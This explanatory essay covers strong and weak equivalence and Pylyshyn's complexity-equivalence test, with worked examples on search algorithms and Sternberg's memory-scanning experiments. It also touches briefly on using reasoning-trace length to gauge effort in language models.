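# Strong equivalence and complexity profiles: do matching reaction times and difficulty show that a system computes like a mind?

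## Same answers, different methods

In cognitive science, two systems are strongly equivalent if they reach the same answers by the same method, and weakly equivalent if they share only their answers. The difference matters because a computer program can reproduce every answer a person gives in a task without showing how the person arrived at them. For example, a pocket calculator and a ten-year-old both give 56 for 7 × 8, but the child has most likely remembered the answer from a multiplication table, while the calculator works it out each time.

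The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition*, proposed a way to help tell such cases apart. Some problems take a system more time or more steps than others, and a system's complexity profile is the way that time or number of steps varies with the problem. Two systems that use the same method should have profiles of the same form. Psychologists have timed people's answers since the nineteenth century, so many human profiles are available for comparison. More recently, researchers have begun comparing them with the profiles of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody wrote down the methods these models use in advance.

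### Three levels of description

The vision neuroscientist David Marr (1982) used the example of a supermarket cash register to distinguish what a system computes, how it computes it and what it is made of.

The computational level covers what the cash register does and why. The register adds because only addition meets shoppers' expectations of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, two piles cost the same whether the customer pays for them together or separately, and returning an item cancels its price. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it performs on them. Most registers use decimal digits, start with the rightmost column and carry when a sum exceeds nine. The implementation level is the physical device, with its gears or transistors. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be using the register's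 algorithm on very different hardware.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. Marr noted that decimal notation makes it easy to tell whether a number is a power of ten but harder to tell whether it is a power of two, while binary notation does the reverse. A choice at the algorithmic level, such as the notation, therefore helps determine which problems are easy and which are hard, even when the function stays the same.

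Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, writes that for a digital computer the three levels are roughly the program's specification, the program and the hardware. Love also reports a long-standing criticism of the middle level, which is that many different programs can do the same job, so a theory that picks one can look arbitrary.

### Weak and strong equivalence

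Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, regardless of how they compute it. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations.

The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, defines strong equivalence more exactly. For any machine that can run both procedures, every intermediate state it passes through under one must have exactly one counterpart under the other, and the counterparts must occur in the same order. Buller applies this to an example from another philosopher, Owen Flanagan. One rule takes a number n and outputs (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n. A rival rule is identical except that it ends by adding 2n − n instead of n. The two rules give the same output for every input, but only a machine following the rival rule has to double n and then subtract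 n.

Flanagan was willing to accept both rules as explanations of the machine. Buller replies that they are incompatible hypotheses about what goes on inside it, so at most one is true. That seems right, at least if we want to know how the machine works rather than what it will print next. For inputs 1 to 5, the long product is zero and both rules return n, so an observer who stopped there would think the machine repeats its input, but for 6 it prints 126. Weak equivalence requires matching outputs for every input, and experiments test only a few, so even a claim of weak equivalence is usually an extrapolation.

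The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* lists three requirements for strong equivalence, all drawn from Pylyshyn: the same mapping from input to output, the same program, and the same functional architecture. The functional architecture is the fixed set of basic operations and resources from which a system's algorithms are built. Each operation is primitive, meaning that it contains no further cognitive steps and is explained by physics or biology.

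### Finding an entry in a list

Suppose a program has to find a name in a list. Linear search starts at the top and compares the name with each entry until one matches. If the name is equally likely to be anywhere in a list of n entries, this takes (n + 1)/2 comparisons on average. Binary search needs an alphabetical list. It compares the name with the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats with the rest. In a list of eight entries, at most four remain after one comparison, two after the second and one after the third, so the search takes at most four comparisons. A hash table uses the letters of the name to calculate the entry's location, and the program looks there. Two names occasionally yield the same location, which requires an extra comparison, but as Pylyshyn notes, the number of steps is roughly independent of the size of the table.

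| Entries in the list | Linear search, average | Binary search, at most | Hash table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.5 | 4 | about 1 |
| 64 | 32.5 | 7 | about 1 |
| 1,024 | 512.5 | 11 | about 1 |

Linear search, binary search and a hash table all find the same entry every time, so an observer could not tell them apart from the answers alone. Counting comparisons would easily distinguish them, provided the lists varied enough in length. On eight entries, linear and binary search make nearly the same number of comparisons, but doubling a long list roughly doubles the number for linear search, adds one for binary search and does not change the number for the hash table.

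Total speed is a poor guide to which algorithm a machine is running. A machine running linear search on 1,024 names could finish before one running binary search if it were a hundred times faster. Pylyshyn's proposed test for a shared algorithm, complexity equivalence, is therefore based on the form of the profile rather than the absolute numbers.

The example also shows why the definition includes basic operations. A hash table needs a machine that can fetch the contents of any address in one step. A machine that keeps its symbols on a long tape can imitate the fetch, but only by moving along the tape, so its profile will no longer be flat.

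### Inferring hidden steps

Nobody can count the comparisons in a person's head, so psychologists measure reaction time, the interval between the presentation of a problem and the response, and assume that more steps take longer. In 1850, the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz timed human nerves by giving people a mild shock at the toe or at the base of the spine and subtracting one reaction time from the other. Donders, in *The speed of mental processes* (1868), used subtraction to time a decision. In one task, a person feels a shock to the foot and presses a key. In another, the shock may come to either foot, and each foot has its own key. The second task adds a decision, so the difference between the two reaction times should be how long the decision takes. If the first task takes 200 milliseconds and the second takes 270, the decision should take 70.

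*Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* sets out the method's two assumptions, that each stage begins only when the one before it has finished and that adding a stage leaves the others unchanged. Critics attacked both before the century ended, and the method fell out of favour until psychologists revived it in altered form in the 1960s.

Errors are the other main source of evidence. Algorithms that agree under ordinary conditions often fail in different ways under difficult ones. Marr found this with two algorithms he and Tomaso Poggio wrote to recover depth by matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use the first, and that something close to the second is roughly right.

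The same reasoning applies to language models. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, report a test in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29. Counting 29 letters one by one is no harder than counting 30, so GPT-4 was not simply counting. The likely explanation for the gap is that the number 30 appears more often in the model's training text.

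Studies that compare two profiles usually report a correlation coefficient, r. It measures how closely two sets of numbers, x and y, follow a straight line when plotted against each other:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and around 0 if there is no linear trend. The units cancel out, so researchers can correlate a person's reaction times in seconds with a program's step counts.

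A high r is weaker evidence of a common method than it may look. In the table above, the columns for linear and binary search correlate at 0.92, although the first grows in proportion to the length of the list and the second with its logarithm. Three points are very few, and more list lengths would show the curve in the second. But r mainly reflects that both columns rise with list length, as they would for nearly any method that searches step by step. r is undefined for the hash table because its column never varies, which makes the denominator zero.

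### What a language model does with a hard problem

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It is trained mainly to predict the next token from the ones before it. To produce a token, the model carries out a forward pass, in which it turns the text so far into lists of numbers and sends them through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the output of the one below, and the last produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and begins the next pass.

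Engineers fix the number of layers in a language model before training. A pass through them takes somewhat more computation when the preceding text is long, but in the standard design it takes no more when the question is difficult. The model uses the same number of layers to produce the token after "2 + 2 =" as to produce the token after a request for the four-hundredth prime number.

The layers' intermediate computations are hard to identify. Training sets billions of parameters automatically, and as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this obscures both what individual parameters are for and how the model reaches its decisions. Ku and colleagues compare researchers, especially those who study models whose internals are a company secret, to psychologists before modern neuroscience, and suggest borrowing the psychologists' tools. Their examples of evidence about the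 algorithms people use are reaction times, error patterns and similarity judgements. Their matching list for artificial systems includes error patterns and similarity judgements but not reaction times. The omission makes sense for a model that must answer at once, because the amount of computation it does for each token hardly varies with the problem.

Reasoning models do have a substitute. These are language models trained to write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Each token of the trace takes another forward pass, and later passes can use what earlier ones wrote. A model that writes 200 tokens on one problem and 4,000 on another runs twenty times as many passes on the second. Researchers therefore measure effort by the length of the trace in tokens. Seconds would be a worse measure because they depend on the chips and on how many other users the machine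 is serving.

A model's trace can be compared with the records psychologists make of people thinking aloud. Pylyshyn warned that people thinking aloud leave out some steps and rationalise others after the fact, and there is no reason to trust a model's text more. The length of the trace is a different kind of evidence, because it shows how many passes the model made, whether or not the words describe them correctly.

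### How sharp is the algorithmic level?

All of this assumes that psychologists can recognise a description of a mental process. Jarecki, Tan and Jenny (2020) tested this in *A framework for building cognitive process models*. They asked 62 researchers, 35 of them professors, which of 116 psychological models were process models, meaning models of how the mind transforms information on the way to behaviour. Respondents classified the models they knew, about 50 on average for professors. Agreement was measured by kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.27 overall, below the benchmark of 0.60 for good agreement. It was 0.33 among professors, 0.17 among postdoctoral researchers and 0.14 among doctoral students.

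Most respondents (51 of 62) thought process models were important, but those who knew Marr's levels disagreed about whether the algorithmic level clarifies what a process model is. Of these 38 respondents, 20 said it does, 16 said it does not, and 2 took a middle position.

Jarecki and colleagues blame the lack of a definition of "process model" and offer one. A process model must posit at least one stage between input and output, and its predictions about that stage must be able to fail independently of its predictions about the output. They cite the priority heuristic as a case where this happened. According to this theory, people choose between two gambles by checking a few features in a fixed order and stopping as soon as one is decisive. The theory predicts which gamble people will take and that they will choose faster when the checking stops early. Experiments supported its predictions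 about choices but not those about the process.

Strong equivalence requires a good process model and matching basic operations, and theorists disagree even more about what those operations are in people. *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (Varma, 2014) describes several candidates. ACT-R, a long-running computer model of the mind, applies one if-then rule at a time. A rival called 4CAPS applies every rule whose conditions are met, all at once. Connectionist models pass activation along weighted links between simple units instead of applying such rules. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* mentions a 1998 survey that listed 24 different proposals. Anyone who claims that a program is strongly equivalent to a person has to say which proposal they are assuming.

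## Pylyshyn's test for a shared algorithm

Pylyshyn wanted experiments to settle what the mind's basic operations are, so that modellers would not have to guess. He developed his test over several years. Pylyshyn (1978), in *Computational models and empirical constraints*, described several ways to compare a program with a person, including one he called relative complexity. A researcher ranks a set of problems by the number of steps the program needs, ranks them again by how long people take or how often they make mistakes, and checks whether the two rankings agree. Pylyshyn then thought such methods were relatively weak. He put more weight on whether a program could do the task and whether its methods would extend to other tasks.

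Two years later, Pylyshyn's article *Computation and cognition* took up what he called the degrees of freedom problem. A modeller who can choose both the program and the basic operations underneath it can alter either one after seeing the data, and so fit almost any result. Pylyshyn therefore demanded separate evidence for each. In his 1984 book of the same title, the chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture* offers two tests of whether a supposed basic operation really is basic. One is whether the operation changes with what a person believes or wants, which matters most in the study of mental imagery. The other is complexity equivalence.

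### No algorithm without an architecture

Two programs use the same algorithm if they go through the same steps, but what counts as one step depends on the machine. Fetching an entry by its address is one step for a modern computer and many for a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that keeps its symbols on a tape. Whether two machines took the same steps is therefore undefined until someone specifies which operations count as single steps. That specification is the functional architecture. In a passage that *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* quotes, Pylyshyn compares providing it to providing the manual for a programming language.

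In Pylyshyn's sense, an algorithm runs directly on an architecture if, for every elementary step of the algorithm, the architecture has a basic operation that turns the same inputs into the same outputs. Binary search does not run directly on a machine that can only retrieve entries by name, because finding the middle of a list requires measuring how far apart the names are in the ordering. It does run directly if the names are numerals and the machine's basic operations include arithmetic.

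A machine can also imitate a step it lacks by using several of its own operations. Computer scientists call this emulation. Pylyshyn holds that the algorithm then runs directly on the imitated architecture, not on the original one.

Without this, explanations become empty. A chess model with "find the winning move" among its basic operations would play perfectly but wouldn't explain how the move is found. Operations can also be too small. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built early computer models of human problem solving, warned that a very fine-grained analysis makes each choice look capricious, because the reason for it lies in a larger plan.

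### Collapsing steps and keeping loops

In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn lists questions about a calculator. Why does it take longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, when it adds large and small numbers equally fast? Why does it find the logarithm of 1 especially quickly? The answers depend on the calculator's method. For example, its designers may have stored the logarithm of 1 in advance. Complexity equivalence uses clues like these to define a relation between programs.

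Complexity equivalence depends on how some measure of effort, such as steps, time or memory, varies with the input. Suppose a program searches a list for a name that is not there. It takes three steps for each entry, to fetch it, compare it with the name and move on, plus two steps to start up and report. A list of n entries therefore takes 3n + 2 steps. Another machine fetches, compares and moves on in a single operation, so the same search takes n + 2 steps. With 10 entries the counts are 32 and 12, and with 20 entries they are 62 and 22. The totals differ, but both grow linearly with the length of the list, and Pylyshyn would treat the two programs as complexity equivalent. His rule allows a theorist to collapse any sequence of operations into one, provided that the sequence has no branches and the effort each operation takes does not depend on the input.

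A loop is different because collapsing it into one operation changes the complexity profile. Suppose a third machine has an operation, "search the whole list", that takes the same time however long the list is. This machine gives the same answers as the other two but is not equivalent to them. They go round their loop n times, so their profile rises with the length of the list, while the third machine's profile is flat. The same applies to a routine that calls itself.

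An operation whose resource use grows with its input therefore cannot be basic, because some smaller operation must be repeating inside it. However, an operation with constant resource use may still contain a fixed sequence of several cognitive steps, so this test can show that an analysis has not gone far enough but can never show that it has.

The psychologist Chow (1994) objects that nobody knows what the psychological primitives are, which makes strong equivalence hard to use as a check on theories. Chow also finds it circular to validate a theory against an algorithm that researchers take from a person's own account of doing the task. The circularity objection is fair for thinking aloud but applies little to reaction-time profiles, since people do not supply a theory along with their times. As for the unknown primitives, Pylyshyn thinks his relation has the advantage that researchers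 can apply it without knowing the architecture in advance, and can hope to work out the architecture from the results.

That hope needs some qualification. Pylyshyn says that measurements of effort from different machines are comparable only up to a linear transform, meaning that a researcher may multiply every figure by one constant and add another. This works for the list search, because 3n + 2 equals 3(n + 2) − 4, but not for every program his collapsing rule covers. Suppose a program has one loop of three operations and another of one. Problem P takes three passes through the longer loop and one through the shorter, for ten operations in total. Problem Q takes one pass through the longer loop and four through the shorter, for seven. If we collapse the three operations into one, P takes four operations and Q takes five, so the harder problem becomes the easier one. A researcher who does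 not know which operations are basic can therefore trust the broad form of a profile, such as whether it is flat or rising, more than the exact ranking of problems.

Pylyshyn's main example is a difference in broad form. The flat profile of a hash table disappears when a Turing machine emulates the lookup, and the number of steps grows, he says, as the square of the number of entries. One way to get a square is by shuttling. If the machine keeps the wanted name at one end of the tape and returns to it after checking each entry, the trips get longer and longer, and their lengths add up to

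1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

That is 36 for 8 entries and 2,080 for 64. A more efficient emulation could avoid most, but not all, of the travel by carrying the name along the tape.

### Stricter than time complexity

Computer scientists classify algorithms by time complexity, which usually means how fast the maximum number of steps grows with input size. Complexity equivalence is stricter because it depends on every property of the input, down to individual symbols. Two algorithms are not complexity-equivalent if their effort varies differently across even one pair of inputs.

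Selection sort and insertion sort both put a hand of n cards in order. In selection sort, the player looks through all the unsorted cards for the lowest, puts it in place and repeats this with the rest. This takes (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, whatever the starting order. In insertion sort, the player takes each card in turn and compares it with the sorted cards, from the highest down, to find its place. If the hand was already in order, each card after the first needs one comparison, for a total of n − 1. If it was in reverse order, the total is n(n − 1)/2. For ten cards, selection sort always takes 45 comparisons, while insertion sort takes from 9 to 45.

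In the worst case, the number of steps grows as n² for both methods, so they have the same time complexity. They are not complexity equivalent, because only insertion sort takes fewer steps when the cards are nearly in order.

Pylyshyn's own example compares insertion sort with merge sort, which sorts each half of the hand separately and then merges the halves. He says both are of order n log n. That is correct for merge sort, but ordinary insertion sort is of order n². A variant called binary insertion, which finds each card's place by repeated halving, needs only n log n comparisons, but the number of cards to shift can still grow as n². The error does not affect his argument, because he could have used any two methods of the same order with different sensitivities.

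Complexity equivalence is strict enough to distinguish programs that many theorists would call the same. In a list of 100 names, a linear search from the top reaches the third name after 3 comparisons, and a linear search from the bottom reaches it after 98, so the two are not complexity equivalent.

In another way, the test is too lax. Flanagan's two rules give the same outputs by different steps, one ending by adding n and the other by adding 2n − n. On a machine that has arithmetic among its basic operations, each rule is a fixed sequence of steps. Each sequence counts as one operation and both profiles are flat, so the rules are complexity equivalent but not strongly equivalent.

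Pylyshyn himself says that complexity equivalence is necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. Two systems whose complexity profiles differ in form cannot share both algorithm and architecture, but systems with matching profiles may still differ. In cases of mimicry, quite different algorithms predict the same reaction times.

### Reaction time as an index of effort

Some psychologists doubted that this could apply to people. They observe only behaviour, so it seems they can do no better than build a model that matches it, and a model that does only that is weakly equivalent to the person. In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued similarly that behaviour alone cannot show which of two behaviourally equivalent models is correct.

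Pylyshyn replies that behaviour provides different kinds of evidence. Linguists record the sentences people produce and ask them to judge the structure of sentences. A theory of grammar has to generate the sentences but not the judgements, which linguists use as evidence about how the sentences are built. Pylyshyn compares the answers in a problem-solving experiment to the sentences, and the reaction times to the judgements.

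Suppose a program responds to 7 × 8 by printing "56" and "900 milliseconds", having calculated the time from a formula fitted to human data. Even if its times matched people's perfectly, we would learn nothing from them about how people multiply. Pylyshyn wants a model to reach the answer by a process that takes more effort on the problems that take people longer. Reaction time is then an index of effort, roughly as sweating is an index of arousal, and the model does not have to output it.

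Pylyshyn also rejects the older view, dating back to Donders, that reaction time directly measures how long a kind of mental event lasts. A person who thinks that 2 + 3 = 5 on two occasions has two brain events, each with its own duration, temperature and volume. We would not expect the temperatures to match, and he sees no reason in advance to expect the durations to match either. Weiskopf points out in *The Place of Time in Cognition* that, on this view, even if dividing 256 by 16 took every possible thinker exactly the same time, the duration would be a property of the physical events and not of that kind of thought.

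A researcher therefore needs an extra assumption to infer the number of steps from response times. Pylyshyn requires time to be proportional to the number of basic steps, or at least to increase with it. If time only increases with steps, the researcher can rank problems by their number of steps but can't infer anything more. Slower responses to longer lists would then rule out a hash table but would not distinguish linear from binary search. To tell a straight line from a logarithmic curve, the researcher has to assume that each step takes about the same time.

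Pylyshyn uses a disk drive to show how the assumption can fail. In some drives, an arm has to move across the disk to reach the data, and the wait depends on how far away the arm starts. This distance may have nothing to do with the contents of the memory or the algorithm, so the same program could take twice as long to fetch the same record on one run as on another.

Averaging over many trials would remove a delay that varied at random, but not one that depended on the layout of the disk. If the records were stored in alphabetical order from the rim inwards, and the arm always started at the rim, later names would take longer every time, so a hash table's response times would resemble those of a linear search.

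Unlike disk drives, people can produce timings deliberately, which makes them harder to time in this respect. For instance, they can imagine an event at the speed they believe it would happen, or work through another machine's steps at a steady pace.

Pylyshyn still trusts reaction times, for a pragmatic reason. He considers an assumption justified if the methods built on it keep revealing general properties of the system. Many of the regularities that psychologists have found fall between 20 and 100 milliseconds per operation, and he assumes that times in this range reflect only basic operations. Longer times must be interpreted more cautiously. In the lexical decision task, for example, people say whether a string of letters is a word. This takes them considerably longer than the few hundred milliseconds they need to read a word, and researchers began to suspect that the times reflected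 some further decision, such as double-checking, as well as the search of a mental dictionary. Practice is another complication, because it can make a slow sequence of operations fast and automatic. Pylyshyn allows that such a sequence may become a new basic operation.

### Buller's objection

Buller argues that anyone who uses times in this way is committed to a claim about the brain. He first looks for another measure of human effort and finds none. Errors cannot distinguish the rival theories he has in mind, because these are all weakly equivalent to the person and so produce the same mistakes. (He accepts in a note that real theories never agree so completely.) Thinking aloud is unreliable too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people who had only read about an experiment predicted the same influences on their thinking that participants reported,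 which suggests that the participants were also guessing. Other psychologists have disputed how far this result extends. But even an honest report that someone applied a certain rule to two lines of a logic problem describes the outcome of many smaller steps. Time is the only measure left, so researchers have to compare the steps in a theory with the seconds a person takes.

Suppose people take longer to solve problem A than problem B. According to theory 1, A requires more steps, and according to theory 2, B does. The times appear to favour theory 1, but a supporter of theory 2 can say that B's steps, though more numerous, run on faster brain processes. Buller cites firing times of 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds for different types of neuron. If each step is one firing, fourteen steps for B at 0.2 milliseconds take 2.8 milliseconds, while ten steps for A at 0.5 milliseconds take 5 milliseconds.

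Buller thinks the legitimacy of this defence depends on how computational states relate to brain states. According to token physicalism, every individual computational state is a brain state, but two states of the same computational type may be brain states of quite different types. Many philosophers who think of the mind as a program accept this view because it lets them study the program without studying the brain. Buller prefers a modest form of type physicalism, according to which each type of computational state corresponds to one type of brain state within a natural kind of system, such as a species. He argues that if token physicalism is true, a computational step doesn't have to take any particular amount of time, so the supporter of theory 2 can legitimately use this defence.

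The obvious reply is to repeat the experiment. If A is slower every time and for everyone, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the steps for B had always run on faster hardware. Buller agrees, but asks what justifies expecting a reason for the regularity. In his view, token physicalism provides no such reason, while type physicalism does, because it implies that the same steps always involve the same types of brain event.

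Even type physicalism is enough only when one problem involves all the steps of the other plus some extra ones. If A and B call for different operations, a supporter of theory 2 can still claim that B's operations are quicker, much as a change in the basic operations reversed the ranking of P and Q. Buller concludes that rival theories have to specify which types of brain state carry out which types of step. Psychologists would then need neurophysiology to identify the mind's algorithms, whereas Pylyshyn had claimed they could do so without it.

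Buller also writes that Pylyshyn equates the time taken with the number of steps. On the page Buller cites, Pylyshyn says only that times can help decide between algorithms if we have an independent reason to think they track the number of steps. That reason would come from other methods that kept leading to the same conclusions. Just before this passage, Pylyshyn suggests that every occurrence of an elementary operation might turn out to take about the same time. This would be an empirical discovery, and duration would then be a tested physical correlate of the operation.

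This seems to answer the main part of the objection. Reaction-time evidence depends on stable durations, and durations can be stable even when the types of brain state differ. A computer's clock can allot the same time to every addition even if two differently designed circuits share the work. Token physicalism allows durations to vary but does not imply that they will. If experiments keep finding uniform durations, that is a reason to believe the durations are uniform, even if no one can yet explain why.

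A supporter of theory 2 can't simply declare that the steps for B are fast. Weiskopf describes how converging evidence would limit that choice. A theorist may choose the time per operation to fit the data from one task, but must then use the same time wherever the operation occurs. If another task requires a different time, the original one is in doubt. Physiology also sets limits. Newell pointed out that the speed of neurons and the time people take to perform simple acts together restrict how many operations can occur in sequence during an act. If an act takes 500 milliseconds and each operation takes at least 50, the limit is ten.

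Elsewhere, when theories come with assignments of brain states, Buller counts it against a theory if its supporters have to revise those assignments after seeing the data. By the same standard, it should count against theory 2 that its supporters appeal to faster hardware only when the reaction times don't fit the theory.

Buller is right, though, about problems that call for different operations. To predict a total time from a count of steps, researchers then need to know how long each operation takes, not just that its duration is stable. He adds that times are informative only about automatic processes, because distraction and fatigue make conscious ones vary so much. That goes too far, since this variation mostly averages out over many trials, although the effect of switching methods between problems does not. In the safest experiments, therefore, people keep to one method and the researcher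 changes only how many times they repeat a single operation, for example by making a list longer.

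## Scanning a memorised list

In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, the psychologist Saul Sternberg (1966) asked students to memorise a short list of digits and then say whether a probe digit was on it. The length of the list varied from trial to trial, but little else did. Reaction times rose in a straight line as the list grew, and Sternberg inferred that the students compared the probe with the digits one at a time. A straight line does not prove one-at-a-time processing, though many psychologists came to treat it as proof.

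### The experiment

Eight students at the University of Pennsylvania took part. Each trial began with one to six different digits, shown one at a time for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second pause and a warning signal, the probe appeared, and the student pulled one lever if it was on the list and another if it was not. A light showed whether the answer was right, and the student then tried to recall the list in order. Half the probes were on the list, whatever its length.

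Each student did 144 trials after 24 for practice. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials and made a mistake in recalling the list on 1.4%, so they nearly always had the right digits in memory. For a list of n digits, the average reaction time in milliseconds was close to

397.2 + 37.9n.

That is about 435 milliseconds for one digit and 625 for six. The line accounts for 99.4% of the variance in the averages.

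Sternberg took the 397 milliseconds to be the time for everything that does not depend on the list, such as perceiving the probe and pulling the lever. The 38 milliseconds would then be the time for one comparison. At that rate, people compare about 26 digits a second, roughly four times as many as they can name silently, so they probably did not answer by reciting the list to themselves.

In a second experiment, six students kept the same list of one, two or four digits for 60 practice trials and 120 test trials. The line was almost the same, 369.4 + 38.3n, even though the students now knew each list very well.

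### What three algorithms predict

Suppose comparing the probe with one remembered digit takes c milliseconds on average. A serial search, which makes one comparison at a time, takes nc milliseconds if it always goes through the whole list of n digits. If it stops at a match, it still takes nc when the answer is no. When the answer is yes, it needs (n + 1)/2 comparisons on average, like the linear search for a name, so search time rises half as steeply with n as it does when the answer is no.

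A parallel search starts all the comparisons at once. Suppose it has unlimited capacity, so that extra comparisons do not slow the others down. If every comparison took exactly c milliseconds, the search would take c milliseconds for a list of any length. But mental processes vary in duration, and a person can correctly answer "no" only after the slowest comparison finishes. The more comparisons there are, the longer the slowest one tends to take.

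The size of this effect depends on how the durations vary. The easiest case to calculate is the exponential distribution, in which an unfinished comparison is equally likely to finish in each new millisecond, however long it has already been running. With n comparisons under way, the first finishes after c/n milliseconds on average. The next takes a further c/(n − 1), and so on, for a total of

c(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

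Each additional digit therefore adds less time than the one before. With c at 38 milliseconds, the three algorithms predict the following search times, if the parallel search can answer yes as soon as it finds the match:

| Digits | Unlimited parallel, no | Unlimited parallel, yes | Serial with stopping, no | Serial with stopping, yes | Serial, whole list, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
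| 2 | 57 | 38 | 76 | 57 | 76 |
| 4 | 79 | 38 | 152 | 95 | 152 |
| 6 | 93 | 38 | 228 | 133 | 228 |

If people stopped searching at a match, the slopes for yes and no answers should differ by about 19 milliseconds per digit. For lists of two to six digits, Sternberg found a difference of 3.1, with a standard error of 3.2. Including one-digit lists raised the difference to 9.6, mainly because students answered yes 50 milliseconds faster than no on those lists. But that makes the line for yes steeper, and early stopping should make it shallower. In the second experiment the difference was only 1.6. Sternberg concluded that people search the whole list even after finding a match.

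Sternberg tested the parallel alternative using a mathematical limit on how quickly the average time taken by the slowest of n independent comparisons can grow with n. Response times for "no" answers grew faster than this limit allows.

Buller cites the continued search after a match as evidence that the brain is inefficient even at simple tasks, and concludes that we should not prefer a theory merely because its algorithm is more economical. Sternberg's explanation makes the continued search look less wasteful. Checking whether a match has occurred may be slow, and the search may have to pause for each check. If a check took 100 milliseconds, a search that checked after each digit would need an average of 3.5 × (38 + 100) = 483 milliseconds to find a match in a list of six. Comparing all six digits and checking once would take (6 × 38) + 100 = 328 milliseconds.

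### A parallel search with the same line

Sternberg's limit applies only if the comparisons do not slow one another down. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, recalls that several psychologists, including Townsend, soon found parallel models in which the comparisons do slow one another down and which produce a straight line.

Suppose all n comparisons start together but share a fixed capacity equally. When k of them are unfinished, each runs at 1/k of full speed. With exponential durations, a comparison at full speed has a chance of about 1/c of finishing in the next millisecond. At 1/k of full speed, its chance is 1/(kc). Since k comparisons are running, the chance that one of them finishes is

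k × 1/(kc) = 1/c.

The k cancels out, so the next comparison finishes after an average of c milliseconds, whether six are running or only one. Each time one finishes, the others speed up. The search ends after n such waits, so it takes nc milliseconds on average, the same as a serial search of the whole list.

If the durations in the serial search are also exponential, the two models predict the same distribution of total times as well as the same average, because the total in each is the sum of n independent waits with the same distribution. Sternberg could not have told the models apart even with millions of reaction times.

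The equal slopes are still good evidence against early stopping within either family of models. In the capacity-sharing model, the matching digit is equally likely to finish in any position, so a parallel search that stopped at the match would need (n + 1)/2 waits on average. Its line for yes would be half as steep as its line for no, as in the serial case. But Sternberg had little evidence that people make one comparison at a time.

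Townsend concludes that a straight rising line mainly shows that capacity is limited. A flat line is more informative because a serial search could produce one only if each comparison sped up in proportion to the length of the list. Many psychologists nevertheless continued to infer serial processing from rising lines, often because they considered it the simpler explanation, but Townsend doubts that it always is. As the textbook chapter *Cognitive Architectures* describes, Schneider and Shiffrin found in 1977 that people who practised with targets that never served as wrong answers could search for them equally fast however many they had memorised. Townsend thinks it is simpler to suppose that practice relaxes the limit on a parallel search than that it replaces a serial search with a parallel one.

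### Experiments that can tell them apart

Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, list three properties that researchers have often confused with the difference between serial and parallel processing: when the search stops, whether the comparisons depend on one another, and how much capacity the system has. A good experiment has to separate these properties from that difference.

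One method keeps the list the same length and makes individual comparisons harder. Suppose a list has two items, and the experimenter can slow either comparison from 40 to 80 milliseconds, perhaps by making the item resemble the probe. A serial search of the whole list takes 80 milliseconds when both comparisons are easy, 120 when one is hard and 160 when both are. A parallel search with unlimited capacity and no random variation takes 40, 80 and 80, because the second hard comparison runs alongside the first. Townsend reports a proof that making both comparisons harder adds less than the sum of the two separate delays whenever the comparisons run in parallel, are independent and must all finish.

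Comparisons that share capacity are not independent, since each speeds up when another finishes. However the system divides its capacity, two easy comparisons need 80 milliseconds of work in total, one easy and one hard need 120, and two hard ones need 160. The capacity-sharing model therefore predicts the same times as the serial search. Psychologists have since used this method on memorised lists of two items. Some people's times fitted a serial search and others' fitted a parallel one, although the average over everyone would have looked serial. For several people, the result changed with the delay before the probe.

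Another design, which Townsend calls the parallel-serial tester, can detect capacity sharing. A person sees two patterns, each of which is either A or B. Suppose that, at full capacity, recognising an A takes 40 milliseconds on average and recognising a B takes 80. In one condition there is one of each, and the person has to say which position holds the A. Either pattern is enough to settle this. A serial search that stops as soon as it can will begin with the A half the time, on average over the two arrangements, so its mean is 60 milliseconds. In the capacity-sharing model, both patterns are processed at half speed, which would take 80 and 160 milliseconds, and the quicker of the two finishes after

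1/(1/80 + 1/160) ≈ 53 milliseconds.

The time for a mixed pair can be compared with the times from two other conditions. When both patterns are A and the question is whether there is any A, both models predict 40 milliseconds. When both are B and the question is whether both are A, they predict 80 milliseconds. The time for a mixed pair should be exactly halfway between these two times if the search is serial, and shorter than that if capacity is shared.

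Townsend reports that in the few experiments with this design, people seemed to process simple patterns in parallel and more complex ones serially. The design assumes that people stop as soon as they can and search in the same way in every condition. Sternberg's equal slopes suggest that people do not stop early when they search a memorised list, so the test may not suit his task. Townsend recommends using more than one method because each covers a different range of models.

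### Anderson's argument from mimicry

Anderson (1978) argues in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that mimicry is a general problem. A theory of a mental task specifies a representation, the form in which the mind holds information, and the processes that operate on it. Anderson argues that psychologists cannot establish the representation from behaviour alone, because a change in the processes can compensate for almost any change in the representation.

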